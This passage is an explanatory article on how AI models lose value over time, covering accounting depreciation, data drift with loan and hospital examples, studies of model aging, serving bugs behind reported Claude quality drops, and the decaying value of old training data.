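# How AI Systems Depreciate: Data Drift, Weakening Training Signals and Model Collapse

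## What depreciation means for a machine and for an AI model

Depreciation is the fall in an asset's value over time. Economists and accountants developed the idea for assets such as lathes, trucks and office buildings, which lose value as they wear, as they near the end of their useful lives, and as better versions come on sale. An artificial intelligence (AI) model is also an asset, since a company pays to build it and expects useful work from it afterwards, but it has no physical parts to wear. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, a photograph or a bank transaction, to calculate an output.

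AI models also lose value, and some get worse at their tasks. A model trained to spot fraud on transactions from 2023 may miss methods used in 2026. A chatbot may lose customers to a cheaper one released last month. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, argue that such losses set AI apart from ordinary capital because AI can decay quickly and without anyone noticing. Whether that is right depends largely on what depreciation means, and the word has several meanings even for a car.

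### Price, performance and the accounting charge

Deterioration is a fall in how well an asset does its job. It often comes with a fall in price, but one can happen without the other. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians, gives the example of a six-month-old car that drives as well as it did when new but sells for 20% less. The manual therefore uses two schedules for every asset: an age-efficiency profile, which shows how much work the asset can do at each age, and an age-price profile, which shows what a buyer would pay for it at each age.

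A machine's capacity and its value fall at different rates because a buyer pays for all the work the machine has left, not just this year's. The manual gives the example of a machine that lasts eight years and loses an eighth of its original capacity each year. Its first year of service is worth $10, prices of new machines rise 2% a year, and future income is discounted at 5% a year. The discounted income from a new machine adds up to $40.12, which is its value. A year later, the machine can still do about 88% of the work of a new one but is worth only 79% as much. After four years, it can do half the work but is worth only 29% as much, because it has just four years left and its capacity will keep falling.

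Obsolescence is a loss of value caused by the arrival of something better or cheaper, while the asset itself works as before. When electronic calculators arrived in the 1960s, the value of existing electromechanical calculators dropped sharply, though the old machines could add as well as ever.

National statisticians count only some losses in value as depreciation. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 rules for national accounts, includes physical deterioration, normal accidental damage and "normal obsolescence". The OECD manual puts unforeseen obsolescence in a separate account, along with losses from wars and natural disasters. So if an unexpected breakthrough made an AI model worthless overnight, a national accountant might not call the loss depreciation. For AI, the broader everyday sense of depreciation, a fall in value whatever the cause, is more useful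 because unexpected losses are a large part of what people worry about.

Depreciation can also mean the charge in a company's books that spreads the cost of a purchase over the years of expected use. Lumen Learning, an open textbook publisher, gives the example of a new $50,000 car that loses about $10,000 of its market value when it leaves the lot. A company that expected to use that car for eight years might charge an eighth of the cost, $6,250, each year. Because the charge allocates a known cost, it can stay the same from year to year while the market price fluctuates, so a steady charge is weak evidence that the asset lost value steadily.

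### Annual rates and half-lives

The standard formula for a stock of capital is

K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + I(t)

K(t) is the value of the stock at the start of year t, I(t) is the amount the owner invests during the year, and δ (delta) is the share of the stock's value that disappears each year. Suppose a firm owns $1,000,000 of machines that lose 20% of their value a year, and it buys $150,000 of new ones. It ends the year with $800,000 + $150,000 = $950,000. To keep the stock at $1,000,000, it would have had to invest $200,000, or δ times the stock. δ combines wear and obsolescence, so two assets can have the same rate for different reasons.

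With no new investment, a fraction (1 − δ)ⁿ of the value remains after n years. One can then turn the annual rate into a half-life, the time in which the value falls to half:

half-life = ln 2 / μ, where μ = −ln(1 − δ)

Here μ is the equivalent rate when the loss occurs continuously rather than once a year. Conversely, a half-life of h years means an annual loss of δ = 1 − 2^(−1/h).

| Annual loss δ | Continuous rate μ | Half-life |
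|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 0.223 | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 year |
| 75% | 1.386 | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.303 | 3.6 months |

δ and μ are nearly equal when losses are small, and the gap between them widens as losses grow. An asset that loses 20% of its value each year takes about three years to lose half its value, rather than two and a half, because each year's loss is taken from a smaller amount.

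All of this assumes the percentage stays the same from year to year. If it changes, there is no single half-life, and a figure measured over the first six months may not hold for the next six.

### Three patterns of decline

A machine with an expected life of ten years can lose its capacity in one of three patterns. Under the pattern economists call geometric, it loses the same percentage of its remaining capacity every year, so the largest absolute losses come early. Under the straight-line pattern, it loses one tenth of its original capacity each year. Under the "one-hoss shay" pattern, it works perfectly until the day it fails. The name comes from the carriage in an Oliver Wendell Holmes poem that runs for a hundred years and then falls to pieces all at once.

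| Age of machine | Steady loss of 20% a year | Straight line | Sudden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 years | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 9 years | 13% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 years | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows how much work the machine can do. The machine's price follows the same path only under the steady-percentage pattern, which is one reason statisticians favor that pattern. A machine that runs at full output until it suddenly fails still loses value every year, because it has fewer working years left. With future income discounted at 5% a year, it would be worth 56% of its original price halfway through its life.

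Statistical offices also use a formula for patterns of decline between a straight line and sudden failure. An asset with a life of T years keeps the fraction (T − n)/(T − b·n) of its capacity at age n. Setting b to 0 gives a straight line, and setting it to 1 gives full capacity until the end. Values in between give a slow decline that speeds up later. With b at 0.5, the asset keeps two thirds of its capacity halfway through its life.

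Most people expect a single machine to behave more like the sudden-failure column than the steady one. Hulten (2008), in *Getting Depreciation (Almost) Right*, shows why a steady percentage can still describe a group of machines well. In a group of a hundred identical machines that each work perfectly until they break, some get heavier use, some are poorly maintained, and a few have accidents, so they break at different ages. The group's total capacity therefore declines gradually, and with the spread of lifetimes that statisticians usually assume, the decline is roughly geometric.

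Ordinary depreciation looks smooth partly because it is averaged over many machines, and the owner of a single machine may not see a smooth decline. A company that relies on one AI model is like that owner. Comparing its experience with the depreciation rate for a whole country's trucks would make AI look erratic, even if the model were no less predictable than a single truck.

### The parts of an AI system

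"AI" can mean several assets that age in different ways. The most familiar is computer hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how better chips keep making existing ones obsolete and how extreme heat may make chips fail sooner. But owners can get more years out of older chips by moving them to less demanding work. Hardware therefore depreciates in the usual ways, at rates that statisticians have tried to measure.

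A model's weights hold what it learned in training, and anyone with access to the file can copy it at almost no cost. Farach and colleagues stress that one model can serve a single user or a million without the extra use making it less effective. The training data is another separate asset, which an owner may keep for years and use to train several models. The United Nations draft classifies AI systems as computer software and puts data and databases together in a separate class.

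The last part is the pipeline, which is all the software that surrounds the weights. It collects and formats the inputs, adds standing instructions, sends each request to a server and turns the model's calculations into an answer. Users interact only with the whole system, so when the answers get worse, they usually can't tell which part caused the decline.

### Why a frozen model does not wear

A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes after training. Running it involves reading the weights and doing arithmetic with them, which does not alter them, so the file is the same after a billion questions as after the first. If a disk fails, a copy on another disk restores the model exactly, whereas a mechanic cannot restore a worn engine exactly. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days, but the probability of each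 answer does not change for a frozen model in an unchanged pipeline.

A little notation makes the consequence clear. Write θ for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's output on an input x, and y for the correct answer. The model's average error at time t is

error(t) = average of loss(f_θ(x), y), over the cases (x, y) that occur at time t

where "loss" is some measure of how wrong the output is. There is no t attached to θ. If the error rises, the cases must have changed, and they can do so in two ways. The inputs can shift, as when a medical model trained on one hospital's scans starts receiving scans from another hospital's equipment. Or the world can change so that the same input now calls for a different answer, as happens to the question of who is prime minister after an election.

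A company's AI service can also get worse because the company replaces its model with a less accurate one. Suppose it trains the new model on more recent data, much of it written by older models, and accuracy falls. The old weights are unchanged, so the company can go back to them if it kept the file, though the old model's knowledge would be outdated.

Finally, better rivals can lower a model's value without affecting its performance. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a theory of AI depreciation on this kind of competition. It defines the depreciation rate as the percentage rate at which the value of a firm's AI capital falls. One term in its formula is the growth rate of the best available AI multiplied by 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of competing firms and θ (unrelated to the weights above) is roughly how strongly value responds to intelligence. For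 illustration, with five firms and θ at 0.5, the multiplier is 1.4. If the best available AI improved by 30% a year, this term would reduce the value of a model that didn't improve by 42% a year. Another term grows as the firm falls further behind the market leader. The theory does not establish how fast real models lose value.

Statisticians have not settled how to treat assets like this. The OECD manual reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics assumed that knowledge gained from mineral exploration loses no efficiency, so it set b in the formula above to 1. For software the bureau chose 0.5, the same as for machinery. Software doesn't wear out either, so 0.5 is better read as a convention than as a finding. The manual notes that solid evidence on these profiles is scarce.

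### Serving faults that look like decay

A frozen model can still seem to get worse when the pipeline around it breaks. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had declined. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) traced part of the problem to a bug that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and whose effect grew from August 29. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5, and the company later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

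Anthropic's full technical account described three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) links one of the three to a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand, which outsiders cannot verify. But aging weights are a poor explanation for a problem that affects only some requests, and repairing the servers would not fix aging weights.

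Something similar happened the next spring. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three product changes for complaints about its coding tool:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. It fixed this on April 10.
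- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the instruction went on April 20.

Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Because the changes reached different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which is roughly how decay would look to an outside observer.

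A fairly simple test can, in principle, distinguish a change in the pipeline from a change in the cases a model handles. The model answers a fixed set of questions every week, and the correct answers don't change. If a frozen model's score on these questions drops, something in the pipeline has changed. If the score holds steady while the model does worse on fresh cases, the cases have changed. In practice, the test can miss problems that its questions don't cover. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems that its users had reported in 2026.

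### The claim that AI decays rapidly and invisibly

Farach and colleagues at Microsoft propose that economists treat "digital labor", the ability of AI systems to do cognitive work, as a factor of production alongside capital and human labor. One reason they give is that traditional capital depreciates along a relatively stable and predictable path, while AI can deteriorate "rapidly - sometimes invisibly". They write that the information behind the AI can degrade because data becomes outdated, training signals diminish, or models retrain on their own synthetic output. They add that a breakthrough in methods can make a recent system obsolete "almost overnight".

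Farach and colleagues compare the degrading of information to mechanical wear, but use does not wear out a frozen model. Outdated data can hurt it only because the world has changed. Synthetic text and a weaker training signal (less informative labels, human text or feedback to learn from) don't affect a model that has finished training, but they do harm the next version when it is trained. Farach and colleagues also say that AI, unlike a lathe, can improve through use. That happens only if somebody feeds the resulting data back into training, which is also how a model ends up being trained on its own mistakes.

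The evidence they offer is thin. For the first group they cite only a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues on models trained on other models' output, which leaves outdated data and diminishing signals without a source. They give no depreciation rate or half-life for any of the mechanisms or for the machines used as a comparison, so "rapidly" could mean a 20% loss in a year or in a week. Ordinary capital can lose its value suddenly too, as the electromechanical calculators of the 1960s show.

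*Scrapyard AI* (2026) is among the later papers to claim that the usefulness of leading models often decays faster than companies write off the hardware that runs them. Checking this requires a measure of a model's working life. Second-hand prices, the usual source for machines, are little help because hardly anyone sells used model weights. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) instead defines the lifespan of a large language model (an LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) as the time its usage stays above half its peak. This measures obsolescence better than deterioration, since scientists may drop a model that works exactly as it did at release. *Wasted large language models* (August 2026) still called for basic data on how long models last and when their use declines.

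## Data drift: how a fixed model becomes wrong as the world changes

Data drift is any change over time in the cases a deployed model receives, compared with its training data. If a frozen model's error rises and stays high, the cause must be drift, unless something in the model's pipeline has broken. But drift is not always harmful. A lender's model can stay exactly right even when its applicants change a great deal. The model can also become badly wrong without any visible change in the applicants.

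### Three kinds of drift

The cases a model meets have a joint probability distribution, P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of an input x and a correct answer y occurs. It splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs. A predictive model is trained to estimate P(y|x), which is how likely each answer is for a given input. For a lender, x might be an applicant's income and y whether the applicant fails to repay the loan.

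- Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the average age of a hospital's patients might rise.
- Prior shift is a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each outcome. An epidemic might make a disease more common.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). A hospital might adopt a new diagnostic protocol, so that the same scan now gets a different label.

These examples come from *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021), which adds that the changes can be sudden, gradual or cyclic. Some authors call concept drift "real drift" and use "data drift" only for changes in the inputs, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes.

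Concept drift makes a model's predictions wrong for the inputs it affects, but under covariate shift the predictions stay right if the model learned the correct relation for the inputs that have become more common.

Prior shift is harder to place, because P(y) is not a separate part of the formula. The overall outcome rate is the average of P(y|x) over all the inputs, so it can only move if one of the two parts moves. If a disease becomes more common because the patients are older, a model that takes age into account can stay right. In the textbook version of prior shift, however, the disease spreads while sick patients look just as sick patients did before, and healthy patients look just as healthy ones did. Any given scan is then more likely to come from a sick patient, so P(y|x) has changed as well. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

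new odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Suppose the share of patients with a disease falls from 10% to 5%. The overall odds go from 1:9 to 1:19, so each patient's odds are multiplied by 9/19, or about 0.47. A patient who used to have a 50% risk now has a risk of about 32%, but the model still predicts 50%. Its percentages are now all too high, though it still ranks patients from most to least risky as well as before, because everyone's odds shrank by the same factor.

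### A loan example

Suppose 30% of low-income applicants and 5% of high-income applicants default on a loan, and each group makes up half of applicants. A model learns these two risks correctly. The average default rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

Then a recession leads more low-income people to apply, and their share of applicants rises to 80%. If the risk within each group stays the same, the average default rate rises to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The lender loses more money, but the model's predictions are still right for both groups, and its average prediction also rises to 25%.

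Suppose instead that the mix of applicants stays at half and half, but layoffs at well-paying companies raise the high-income risk to 15%. The applications look the same as before, and the model still predicts 5%, a third of the true risk. The average default rate rises to 22.5%, which is less than the 25% in the recession example. A lender who watched only the default rate would therefore be more alarmed by the recession, even though the model's predictions were still correct in that case.

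The model's average error can mislead in the same way. In the table below, each default counts as 1 and each repayment as 0, and the error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome.

| | At the start | More low-income applicants | Riskier high-income applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 17.5% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Model's average prediction | 17.5% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Squared error of the old model | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.174 |
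| Squared error of a retrained model | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.169 |

The old model's error rises by more than a third in both cases. When low-income applicants become more common, retraining would not reduce the error, because the new applicants are harder to predict (the outcome is less certain at a 30% risk than at a 5% risk). When high-income applicants become riskier, only about a ninth of the rise comes from the model being out of date, but that could still ruin a lender who had set interest rates for a 5% risk.

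Defaults also take months or years to show up. Until they do, one can detect only drift that changes the inputs, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly proves that, for models that rank shares, error forecasts based only on the inputs detect pure concept drift no better than chance.

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes a real case of concept drift. After Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who went on to have one dropped from 7.5% to 1.8%. The same illness was now a much weaker sign that a consultation would follow.

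### When changed inputs do harm

The lender's model stayed accurate under covariate shift because its predictions were already right for both groups. Real models learn from limited data and often do badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore splits a fall in performance into three parts, caused by a different mix of familiar inputs, a changed P(y|x) on those inputs, and unfamiliar inputs.

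Some types of model fail predictably on unfamiliar inputs. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree's prediction is an average of outcomes in the training data. As *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains, the forest therefore can't predict a value outside the range of those outcomes. If a share traded between $90 and $110 during the training year and then climbs to $130, a random forest trained on the price itself can't predict more than $110, though a linear model can follow the trend upward. The problem came up in forecasts of corn yields, where some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. *Progression* (2024) compared four methods in simulations that went well beyond the training range and found that an ordinary random forest did worst.

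Missing information can also make covariate shift look like concept drift. Suppose high-income applicants become riskier because more of them are freelancers, and the lender doesn't record how applicants earn their money. The lender sees concept drift, since the same income now goes with a higher risk. If the model's inputs included type of work, the same change might be only covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives missing variables as one reason changes in P(y|x) are common in tabular data, such as income records. Missing variables are less of a problem for photographs, because people tend to label the same picture the same way.

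### An experiment on aging models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, carried out what they describe as the first analysis of AI "aging". They define a model's age as the time since somebody last trained it on current data. Their 32 datasets came from four industries:

| Industry | Datasets | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 11 stocks | Next day's closing price |
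| Air travel | 15 US airports | Departure delays |
| Hospitals | 4 outpatient facilities | Delays before examinations |
| Weather | 2 series from Basel | Next day's temperature and humidity |

The researchers tried four types of model on each dataset, making 128 model-dataset pairs: ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, gradient boosting (which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors) and a neural network. They made sure each model was reasonably good when new, explaining roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. They also chose data without abrupt changes in the outcome, because models are already expected to become less accurate after those.

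For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random deployment date t₀, trained the model on the year of data ending on that date, and tested it on data from dT days later. They then computed

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as it was at deployment, and a value of 2 means that its squared error has doubled.

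The models degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs, but in different ways. In some pairs the error grew gradually, at a linear rate or slower, and occasionally fell again. In others it rose sharply after a long period of good performance. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error jumped, more like a machine suddenly breaking than one losing a steady percentage each year.

Sometimes the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad runs widened. This may be the hardest pattern to notice, because the model still looks fine on average.

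Seasons also mattered. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on only three months of weather data, its errors followed a yearly cycle with higher peaks than those of the same network trained on a full year, probably because the three months didn't cover every season.

### Does drift explain the aging?

Vela and colleagues conclude that aging is separate from drift, though drift can trigger it and partly explain it. They point out that some models stayed accurate for years on data that had clearly drifted, including patient data with a downward trend. Two models could also behave completely differently on the same dataset, and the time when one broke down did not match any particular change in the data. The researchers also used random deployment dates, which they think minimized the influence of drift.

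The last argument is weak because picking the training year at random doesn't remove the drift. If share prices rise for ten years, a model trained in any of those years will later be applied to higher prices. Without any drift, a model would be applied to the same mix of cases at every age, so its average error could not depend on its age. (Series with long swings complicate this a little, since the weeks just after training tend to resemble the training data more than later weeks do.) Some form of drift therefore seems necessary for the aging they measured.

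Their check for stable data also misses a lot. An outcome with no abrupt changes can still drift slowly, and its relation to the inputs can change with little visible change in either. In the same experiment, Vela and colleagues trained a linear model of patient waiting times on successive three-month windows, and the effects of age and gender varied between positive, negative and none. Some of that variation is probably noise, but concept drift would produce the same pattern.

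Two models can age differently on the same data, which is unsurprising because a rising trend can make a random forest inaccurate without harming a linear model. Vela and colleagues report explosive failures in data with "very moderate and predictable growth". Even moderate growth is a form of drift and eventually takes the data outside the range a model learned from, but they did not test whether this caused the failures.

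The amount of drift is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will suffer, because the effect of a given change also depends on the type of model, its settings and the length of its training period. But drift acting on a particular model is enough to explain this variation, without a separate aging process.

### Comparing an old model with a new one

Another problem with the error ratio is that it can rise even when the model is still right. In the loan example, it would rise to 1.38 when more low-income people apply. A ratio above 1 can mean that the model is out of date or that the cases have become harder.

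Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, give the example of models that classify American high school portraits as male or female. Over the decades the two groups became harder to tell apart in the photographs, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model failed to adapt. The researchers propose dividing the old model's accuracy in a given year by the accuracy of a model trained on data from that same year.

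Ji and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Their data covered more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They tested 242 medical outcomes, such as a new diagnosis or an abnormal lab result, year by year from 2015 to 2020, for a total of 1,010 tasks. For each task they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then compared the two on current patients. The older model was clearly worse in only 98 tasks, or 9.7%. Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic changed how people used healthcare.

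The more common method is to check whether the old model does worse now than it did a year ago. This method flagged 72 tasks, but the comparison with a new model did not confirm 35 of them. It also missed 61 of the 98 tasks where a new model did better than the old one. One of these was predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020. The 2019 model did better in 2020 than it had in 2019, so the method did not flag it, but a model trained on 2020 data did better still.

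A model can also be accurate on average but out of date for some people. Ji and colleagues found at least one affected group of patients in 93% of the tasks. Their algorithm searched for the groups where the old model did worst, which makes a high figure more likely. However, they confirmed the results on patients excluded from the search.

The 9.7% and the 91% are not directly comparable. Ji and colleagues looked at models only one year behind, predicted different things and required a clear gap. Vela and colleagues followed models for longer and gave no numerical cut-off for degradation. *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift* (Víquez Segura, 2023) repeated Vela and colleagues' experiment on American avocado sales and New York taxi trips, and found that the choice of cut-off matters a lot. The thesis counted a prediction as degraded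 if its percentage error was above 15%. In the same experiment, using gradient boosting on the avocado data, 11.7% of predictions were degraded, but 91.4% of the models had at least five degraded predictions.

The thesis did reproduce some of the patterns. Gradient boosting predicted taxi demand well for about a year before its errors became much more variable, while a linear model got worse gradually. However, only 170 of the 1,500 linear models were accurate enough at the start to include.

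### Drift in deployed systems

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to estimate how likely each of more than 5 million patients is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined how a version trained on 2016 data, which went into use in January 2019, performed on patients from 2016 to 2020. In 2016, 18.3% of patients with scores in the top tenth were hospitalized or died within 90 days. By 2020 the share had fallen to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false alarms. There was no significant decline before the pandemic.

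Most of this fall occurred because the outcomes became rarer. Over the same period, the share of all patients who had one dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%. The score always flags a tenth of patients, so if it catches the same proportion of the bad outcomes, the share of correct flags falls from 18.3% to about 14.5% (18.3% × 2.97/3.76). The score did catch about 48% of the bad outcomes in both years. The flags became less useful to the staff who relied on them, but a new model that ranked patients equally well would have had the same problem.

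Something similar happens with models that predict which claims an insurer will deny. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, one performance measure fell from 0.881 over the first month to 0.777 over the full year. That measure depends on how common denials are, and the denial rate had fallen from 44.8% to 33.0%. Another measure, which doesn't depend on the denial rate, fell by only 0.035.

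That second measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. For a hospital model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted percentages are right. One test of calibration is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low risks too low.

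*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked both measures for four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organization over 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time.

| What the system predicts | AUC before deployment | AUC after six months or more | Slope before deployment | Slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
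| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialty clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The intensive care and sepsis models lost calibration within their first six months of use. Their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86, while each AUC fell by only 0.01. Missing and late inputs, such as lab results still pending when the model ran, correlated with the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients did. This is only a correlation across four systems, but if late lab results caused the loss, getting them to the model on time could help more than retraining it.

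A model's performance can fall much further over longer periods. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, trained a replica of a commercial sepsis model and found that its AUC fell over a decade from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Poor calibration matters most when someone adds up the predictions. Hospitals, for example, can add up emergency patients' predicted admission risks to estimate how many beds they will need. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated this with real records from a children's emergency department. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its error in the daily bed count nearly quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6. In another simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission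 prediction*, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. That study's starting figures come from the model's training data, so the initial bed error is lower than it would have been on new patients.

Lenders face the same problem with default rates. Upstart (2026), an American company that uses AI to assess borrowers, publishes a monthly index of how far the economy has pushed defaults above or below their long-run average. On November 3, 2026 the index stood at 1.53, so by the company's estimate economic conditions had made defaults 53% more common than average. If a frozen model had been trained in average conditions, a borrower it rated at a 10% risk of default would now have a risk of around 15%. Upstart regularly recalibrates its models and adjusts its interest rates and approvals to match, so a high index doesn't mean that its own loans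 are doing badly.

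## How quickly training data loses its value

When drift makes a model outdated, its owner can train a new one, but drift can make the training data outdated too. A bank training a new fraud model may have ten years of past transactions, and the oldest may show tricks that criminals no longer use. How much the old records are worth depends on how fast fraud methods change and how many records the bank has.

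### Measuring what old data is worth

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, express the value of old data as an equivalent amount of new data. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on a dataset A, collected at time 0.
2. Test it on data from a later time T, and record its loss L, a measure of how wrong its predictions are.
3. Train models of the same design on datasets of various sizes from time T, and test them on other data from time T.
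4. Find the size of the time-T dataset, B, that gives the same loss L.

The effectiveness of dataset A at time T is |B|/|A|, where B is a dataset from time T that trains a model to perform equally well at that time, and the bars stand for size. Suppose a model trained on 100 MB of text from 2012 predicts 2018 text as well as a model trained on 60 MB of text from 2018. The 2012 text then has an effectiveness of 0.6 in 2018, so it has lost 40% of its value for this task.

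Both models are tested on the same 2018 text, so if that text is harder to predict, the difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of older training data. Vela and colleagues' error ratio lacks this control and could rise just because the cases had become harder.

When a dataset loses half its effectiveness, the predictions of a model trained on it get worse by less than half, because extra training data brings diminishing returns. If doubling a dataset cuts a model's avoidable error by 10%, a dataset with an effectiveness of 0.5 would give an avoidable error about 11% higher than new data of the same size.

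### Half-lives on Reddit

Valavi and colleagues tried this on posts and comments from Reddit, a discussion site with forums for thousands of topics. They sorted the text by month from 2012 to 2018 and trained a small version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to predict the next word. Their version had 44.9 million parameters, or weights.

For each month, they trained models on samples of 1.25 million to 40 million words and fitted a learning curve, which is a formula for how the loss falls as the amount of data grows. They used the curve to work back from the loss to the size of B, so they did not need to train a model on every possible amount of data.

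To compare topics, they used datasets of 100 MB and fitted the curve e^(−μt) to the effectiveness after t years. The table shows their decay rates as annual losses, calculated as 1 − e^(−μ).

| Forum | Decay rate μ | Half-life in years | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.004 | over 100 | 0.4% |
| Relationships | 0.010 | 66.7 | 1.0% |
| Movies | 0.026 | 26.5 | 2.6% |
| Technology | 0.054 | 12.8 | 5.3% |
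| All of Reddit | 0.084 | 8.2 | 8.1% |
| American football (NFL) | 0.100 | 6.9 | 9.5% |
| Baseball | 0.122 | 5.7 | 11.5% |
| Politics | 0.151 | 4.6 | 14.0% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 0.189 | 3.7 | 17.2% |
| World news | 0.233 | 3.0 | 20.8% |
| Hockey | 0.245 | 2.8 | 21.7% |

The order is mostly as expected, since people on the history forum discuss events long past. Valavi and colleagues think the sports differ partly because of their schedules. Basketball and hockey teams played 82 games a season and football teams only 16, so there was less football news to make old text outdated. Baseball doesn't fit this explanation, because its teams play 162 games. They suggest that longer careers keep baseball text relevant, but they did not test this.

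Training data also doesn't always lose value at a steady annual rate. Politics text from October 2012 lost most of its value during 2015 and was least valuable in February 2016, nine months before the US presidential election. The value of hockey text rose and fell with the seasons, so old data sometimes regained some of its value. The researchers chose the exponential curve by eye because it fitted the overall trend better than the one alternative they tried.

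The longest half-lives are extrapolations, because the data covers less than seven years. At the fitted rate, the history text would have lost only 2% or 3% of its value in that time, so a half-life of over 100 years assumes that the same slow decline continues for generations. The figure for all of Reddit is better supported. In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues also used earlier Reddit text and found that 100 MB was worth about 50 MB of current text after roughly seven years.

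### Newer measurements on web text

The Reddit text is now at least eight years old, and the model was tiny by current standards. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used models about nine times larger, with 411 million parameters. They trained each one on a single year of web text and tested it on other years. Their three text collections covered years between 2013 and 2025. They measured the extra loss from using the wrong year:

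ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. The extra loss grew smoothly as the gap between the two years widened. It was larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text than the other way round. One likely reason is that newer text still mentions older events, while older text cannot mention events that had not yet happened.

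These results confirm that web text ages, but they measure loss rather than equivalent amounts of data, so they aren't directly comparable with the Reddit half-lives. Some of the change also came from how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, which gathered the web pages, widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

Test results also become less useful with age. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 openly available models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks, and found that older scores predicted future scores less accurately. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all past years' scores, cut the prediction error by about a third. On a set of coding problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the available score was 12 months old instead of one month old.

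### Why a large archive loses a larger share

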